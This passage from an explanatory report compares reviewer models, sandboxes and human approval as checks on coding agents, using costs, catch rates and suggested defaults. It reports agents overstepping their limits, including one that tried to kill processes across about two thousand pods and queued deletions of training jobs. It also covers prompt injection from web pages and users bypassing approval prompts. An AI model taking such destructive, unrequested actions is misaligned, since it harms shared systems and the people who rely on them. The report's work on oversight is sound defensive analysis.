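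Much of the spread comes from how visible the harm is. A reviewer can recognise a plainly destructive command from its text, but in the stress test the harmful command often differed from the permitted one only in the owner or the ticket number. The last two rows also depend on how often the agent attempts something harmful, so they aren't miss rates. An injection that the agent ignores never reaches the reviewer.

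The versions also differ, and because the cases changed with them, these results don't show how much the reviewer has improved since April. Rerunning the 128 requests on a current version would help answer that. The original runs cost $16.09 in model use.

The April result is most relevant to someone who gives an agent brief instructions on a shared cluster, and the injection tests are most relevant to someone whose agent reads unfamiliar web pages. None of these figures replaces a test on the organisation's own actions.

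### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of agent, reviewer and policy that was tested. Apollo Research expects to repeat its test campaigns when a developer releases a new reviewer or when new agent models become riskier. An organisation should also retest after it edits its rules or gives the agent a new tool.

Labels can also go out of date when policy changes. Anthropic now allows pushes straight to a project's main branch, so a case that a tester marked as harmful in March may have become legitimate, and an unrevised test set would count the correct decision to allow it as a miss.

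Products also change quickly. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) already covers version 2.1.283. The version should stay fixed during a test. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents under access restrictions, kept Claude Code at version 2.1.206 for every model except Opus 5, which that version couldn't run. It used a later version for Opus 5, recorded the exception, and excluded the failed requests rather than counting them against the model.

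When two versions are tested on the same cases, only the cases on which they disagree help show which is better. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares ways of running coding agents on 45 tasks, applies an exact binomial test to those disagreements, and the same test works for reviewers. Suppose a new reviewer is tested on 200 harmful cases, catches 12 that the old one missed, and misses 4 that the old one caught. Misses fall from 24 to 16, or from 12% to 8%. If the two reviewers were equally good, each of the 16 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur 7.7% of the time. With 400 cases and a split of 24 to 8, the figure is 0.7%.

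It also helps to run the old version of the reviewer twice, because some of its decisions will change even without an update. The cases that only the new version misses are worth reading one by one, even when the total has improved. If they are all deletions on a live database, the update has made the reviewer worse where a miss does the most harm.

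## Combining the checks and budgeting their cost

Once an organisation has tested its checks, it has to decide what order to run them in and what happens when one flags an action. A rule or a sandbox costs almost nothing per action, a reviewer model costs a little, and a person costs the most, so it makes sense to run the cheaper checks first and let them settle as many cases as they can.

### One pipeline for 10,000 actions

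OpenAI applies the checks in this order for its own staff. The sandbox, network limits and command rules come first, and the reviewer model judges the requests that remain. Administrators set the main limits centrally, and users can't override them. Logs keep the user's prompts, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls and any blocked network requests. When a security alert flags unusual activity on an employee's machine, another model uses these logs to work out what the user had asked for, and the security team reviews its analysis.

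In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer model judged 720 and denied 7, and only 3 of the denials led to a question to the user. Without the reviewer, a person would have had to review all 720. At 16.3 seconds each, the median for a conventional prompt, this would take about 3.3 hours. At 33.2 seconds each, the median for a request that explains its consequences, it would take about 6.6 hours, or $600 at $90 an hour, while answering the 3 questions would take less than two minutes.

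Trębacz and colleagues say Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with the reviewer, which fits the snapshot's drop from 720 stops to 3. The ratio depends heavily on the sandbox. If the sandbox had contained 88% of the actions rather than 93%, the reviewer would have received 1,200 requests, two thirds more. An organisation that finds review too expensive should look first at which actions its sandbox excludes.

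The share of requests sent to a person matters just as much. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built his own filter before Anthropic released one. According to Anthropic, a small model approved about 90% of actions as routine, and the software sent anything sensitive to a person on the workplace chat service Slack. If 10% of the 720 requests went to a person, they would have 72 to review, which would take about 40 minutes of careful reading.

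### Ten harmful actions among the 720

To compare three arrangements, suppose that 10 of the 720 actions are harmful. The figure of 10 is invented and probably too high for OpenAI's traffic.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped, of 10 | Requests a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides everything and catches 13.6% | 1.4 | 720 |
| A reviewer model catches 83% and denies them outright | 8.3 | 0 |
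| The same model passes its flags to a person, who approves 46% of the harmful ones | 4.5 | about 11 |

About three of the 11 requests are for harmless actions, assuming the 0.4% false-block rate of Claude Code's reviewer. The comparison combines rates from different studies, so it is only an illustration. The 13.6% comes from paid testers shown a plainly dangerous command, the 83% from 52 overeager actions inside Anthropic, and the 46% from Yan's participants, who judged fairly mild oversteps.

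The comparison is also unfair to the person who decides on every action. Yan's participants were much better at refusing than Anthropic's testers, which accounts for all of the apparent gain from 1.4 to 4.5. If the same person had the same catch rate in both setups, passing on only the model's flags would always stop fewer harmful actions, because the person would never see the ones the model missed. Someone who refuses 54% of harmful actions would stop 5.4 of the 10 by reading all 720 requests and 4.5 by reading only the 11 flags, though reading only the flags would save several hours.

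The difference between 8.3 and 4.5 is better supported because both arrangements start from the same flags, and a person who can only release flagged actions can't increase the number stopped. The number released depends on the person and the wording of the request. At the 24% approval rate people had when a request explained its consequences, about 6.3 would stay blocked.

The user can also overturn a denial. If the agent took three in seven of the denied actions back to the user, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and the user approved 46% of the harmful ones, about 1.6 harmful actions would run after all, leaving 6.7 stopped instead of 8.3.

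### When to deny and when to ask

Asking a person about a flagged action makes sense if it rescues enough legitimate work to pay for the harm it lets through. Let g be the share of flagged actions that are harmful, u the share of those that the person approves, and v the share of harmless flagged actions that the person approves. With L, b and r as before (the loss from a harmful action, the cost of a false block and the cost of a review), a question is better than a denial when

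(1 − g) × v × b > g × u × L + r

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. About one in six of the actions it flags will then be harmful. Yan's figures imply that people in the triage group approved about 89% of the three necessary actions that the model escalated and 46% of the overreaching ones. If a false block wastes $7.50 of somebody's time and a careful review costs $0.83, asking a person is better than blocking a flagged action outright only when the possible loss is below about $60. If a false block wastes an hour of work worth $90, the threshold rises to about $820.

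If the agent can usually find another route and a false block costs only ten cents, asking a person costs more than it could save. Denial is therefore the better default for most flagged actions. It is also the only workable option when nobody is available to answer. During an overnight run, the system can deny the action, let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it, and leave the question for the morning.

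Asking a person is more useful when they know something the software can't find out, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests that software block the violations it can establish and send the cases it marks "unknown" to a person, stating what evidence is missing. The researchers haven't tested this arrangement.

The effort needed to overrule a denial matters too. A prompt with a "yes" button encourages quick approval. With Codex's list of recent denials, a user who needs a denied action can still approve it, but is less likely to do so out of habit. For leaks of secrets and other losses that no ordinary task justifies, the software shouldn't prompt the user at all.

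### Tokens, delay and interruptions

A reviewer model has to read part of the session every time it judges an action. When Anthropic released its reviewer in March, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* of a small effect on token use, cost and delay. The two-stage design limits this effect. At the published rate of 8.5% for ordinary calls, about 60 of the 720 would need the slower reasoning stage. In August, Anthropic stopped charging for the reviewer's tokens in Claude Code on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so for those customers the remaining effect is mostly delay.

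Reviews can still make up a large share of an agent's activity. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer complained that the reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models the customer had chosen. The customer's dashboard showed 12,092 turns in a month across all models. This is one customer's experience, and turn counts don't measure cost, since a review may be much shorter than a coding turn. OpenAI says in its April account that it monitors the added delay, but gives no figure for it.

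When ordinary software can do a check, it takes much less time and computation than a language model. The monitor that tracks where files came from took a median of 24 milliseconds per check and made no language model calls. Running such checks first gives the reviewer better information and, in clear cases, makes review unnecessary.

Each additional check brings its own false alarms. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) describes a separate classifier in Codex that looked for signs of hacking but also flagged legitimate defensive work, such as assessing a known vulnerability in a software library. In the worst cases, it stopped the task. Someone who measures only the approval reviewer would miss these false alarms.

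The time people spend on approvals doesn't fall in proportion to the number of prompts. In Yan's study, people who decided all 18 actions spent 142 seconds on average, and those who saw only 10 spent 120. They had 44% fewer prompts but spent only 16% less time. The average time per prompt rose from about 8 seconds to 12, perhaps because the model had already dealt with the easy ones. People who wrote their own rules saw about 11 prompts and spent 129 seconds, including the time to set up the rules.

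These figures cover the time spent on the request but not the time needed to get back to other work. If each interruption took one more minute of the approver's time, which is an assumed figure, 720 of them would add 12 hours, far more than the decisions themselves take. The agent is also idle until somebody answers. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Zhou described a run that lasted from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A single unanswered prompt could have stopped the run before it produced them.

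### Users who avoid the prompts

Many people respond to frequent prompts by writing rules to skip them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Few of these rules were narrow. Five per cent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command for a program such as Python, which can run almost anything.

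A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If a quarter of the 720 actions came from such sessions, and the harmful ones were spread evenly, a person making all the approval decisions would stop 1.0 of the 10 harmful actions instead of 1.4. Broad allow rules would lower the number further. An organisation that requires approval for every command should count how many commands reach an approver before it relies on the policy.

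The ways people work around approval prompts are a strong argument for a reviewer that interrupts less. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one software practitioner clicks through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions. Others limit the agent to a particular file or folder, which also reduces the number of prompts but keeps a boundary in place.

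### Claims about productivity

Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. The figure doesn't establish that fewer interruptions caused the difference, though they could well have. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and the people who adopt a new mode may already be the most active users.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this kind of self-selection at another company, a mid-sized software firm where it studied 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers who adopted AI coding tools early were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted the tools. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide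 trends. Anthropic could do the same with auto mode, or assign the mode at random.

Gusto, a company that makes payroll and other software for small businesses, found that the reviewer denied at least one action in about 10% of its sessions. If a typical session sent 26 harmless actions to the reviewer and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, false blocks alone would produce the same share. Anthropic presents the 10% figure as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but someone would have to read the denied actions to know how many were rightly blocked.

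### Human review of finished code

An agent that stops less often produces more work for people to check afterwards. Suppose a team reviews 100 pull requests a week at 15 minutes each. A 25% increase in pull requests would add more than six hours of reviewing a week, about as much time as a careful approver would need for the 720 approval requests.

He and colleagues watched this bottleneck develop. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

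| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

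The effect on quality is uncertain. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the researchers had no data on defects that take months to appear or on whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, after allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change.

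The study covers one company that encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, not counting the cost of anyone's time.

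He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without a human reviewer. These decisions matter more if a team has already replaced human approval of individual actions with a reviewer model. If another model then approves the finished code, the work might not be seen by a person at any stage, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

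### Current defaults

Both developers offer model review, but their defaults differ. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless a user or administrator had already chosen another setting. It remained optional at first for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude Code through the programming interface or a cloud provider, though Anthropic planned to change this within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

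Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, so an administrator should check the setting rather than infer it from the plan. Administrators can also fix the mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, according to OpenAI's documentation from May. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that a release on 7 August added a command-line option to turn the reviewer on, which suggests that the reviewer was still optional then. OpenAI has also removed the "untrusted" policy, the setting that relied most on human approval. Under that policy, Codex asked before every command that changed something, even if the sandbox already restricted that command. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) dates the removal to 20 August.

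### Whether a model or a person should decide

The argument for making model review the default is that many people approve nearly everything or switch approval prompts off, while a reviewer model doesn't tire after many requests. Model review also works when nobody is watching. In one long session inside Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs using hundreds of processors. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Waiting for approval from someone who had gone home for the night would also have stopped the commands, but it would have stopped the rest of the agent's work too.

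The case is weaker for a person who reads each request. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip the checks, and for tasks where the small gain in safety doesn't justify careful approval. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the 81% miss rate on unclear requests about shared systems is a good reason to take that advice seriously.

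Some of Anthropic's customers already make such exceptions. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but approves each call himself when a session touches production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, a manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, before they reach the reviewer.

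The illustration with 10 harmful actions shows why it is better for a person to review only exceptions than to take a second look at everything. The reviewer model misses 1.7 of the 10. If a person then read the roughly 709 actions that the model allowed, caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, and made mistakes unrelated to the model's, they would stop 0.2 more in three hours. With requests that explain their consequences and a 76% catch rate, they would stop 1.3 more in about six and a half hours. If only 20 of the actions could do serious damage, the person could read those carefully in 11 minutes and cover the most serious potential losses.

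The person should see those 20 even when the model has allowed them. The request shouldn't show the model's approval, since people may look less closely if they know a check has passed. Planting some requests that should be refused can show whether the approver reads them. If the approver accepts most of these, improving the requests or changing the approver should come before adding more prompts.

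The table applies this to common kinds of action. A team with unusual risks or its own test results will want to change some rows.

| Kind of action | Check before it runs | If the check objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary project files or running tests in a sandbox | Sandbox and rules | The agent works within the limit or requests an exception |
| Editing project files that have a saved earlier version | None for each edit; tests and review of the finished change | The agent or the user corrects or reverses the change |
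| Editing credentials, security settings or files that control live systems | Reviewer model, with a person for changes to live systems | Deny |
| Routine network requests and installing software | Narrow allow rule, otherwise reviewer model | Deny and let the agent find another route |
| Deleting or stopping something on a shared system | Lookup of the owner and exact target, then reviewer model | Deny, or ask a person if only the owner is in doubt |
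| Sending secrets or private data to an outside address | Deny rule where a fixed rule can cover it, otherwise a hard denial by the reviewer model | Deny, with no approval button |
| Sending a message, publishing or spending money | Person, who sees the recipient, content and amount | Don't send, publish or pay |
| Changing a live database, production infrastructure or access rights | Reviewer model and then a person, with the consequences and the way to undo them | Deny if either objects |
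| Merging finished code | Tests and a reviewer model, plus a person for code the team has marked as important | Return it to the agent or its author |
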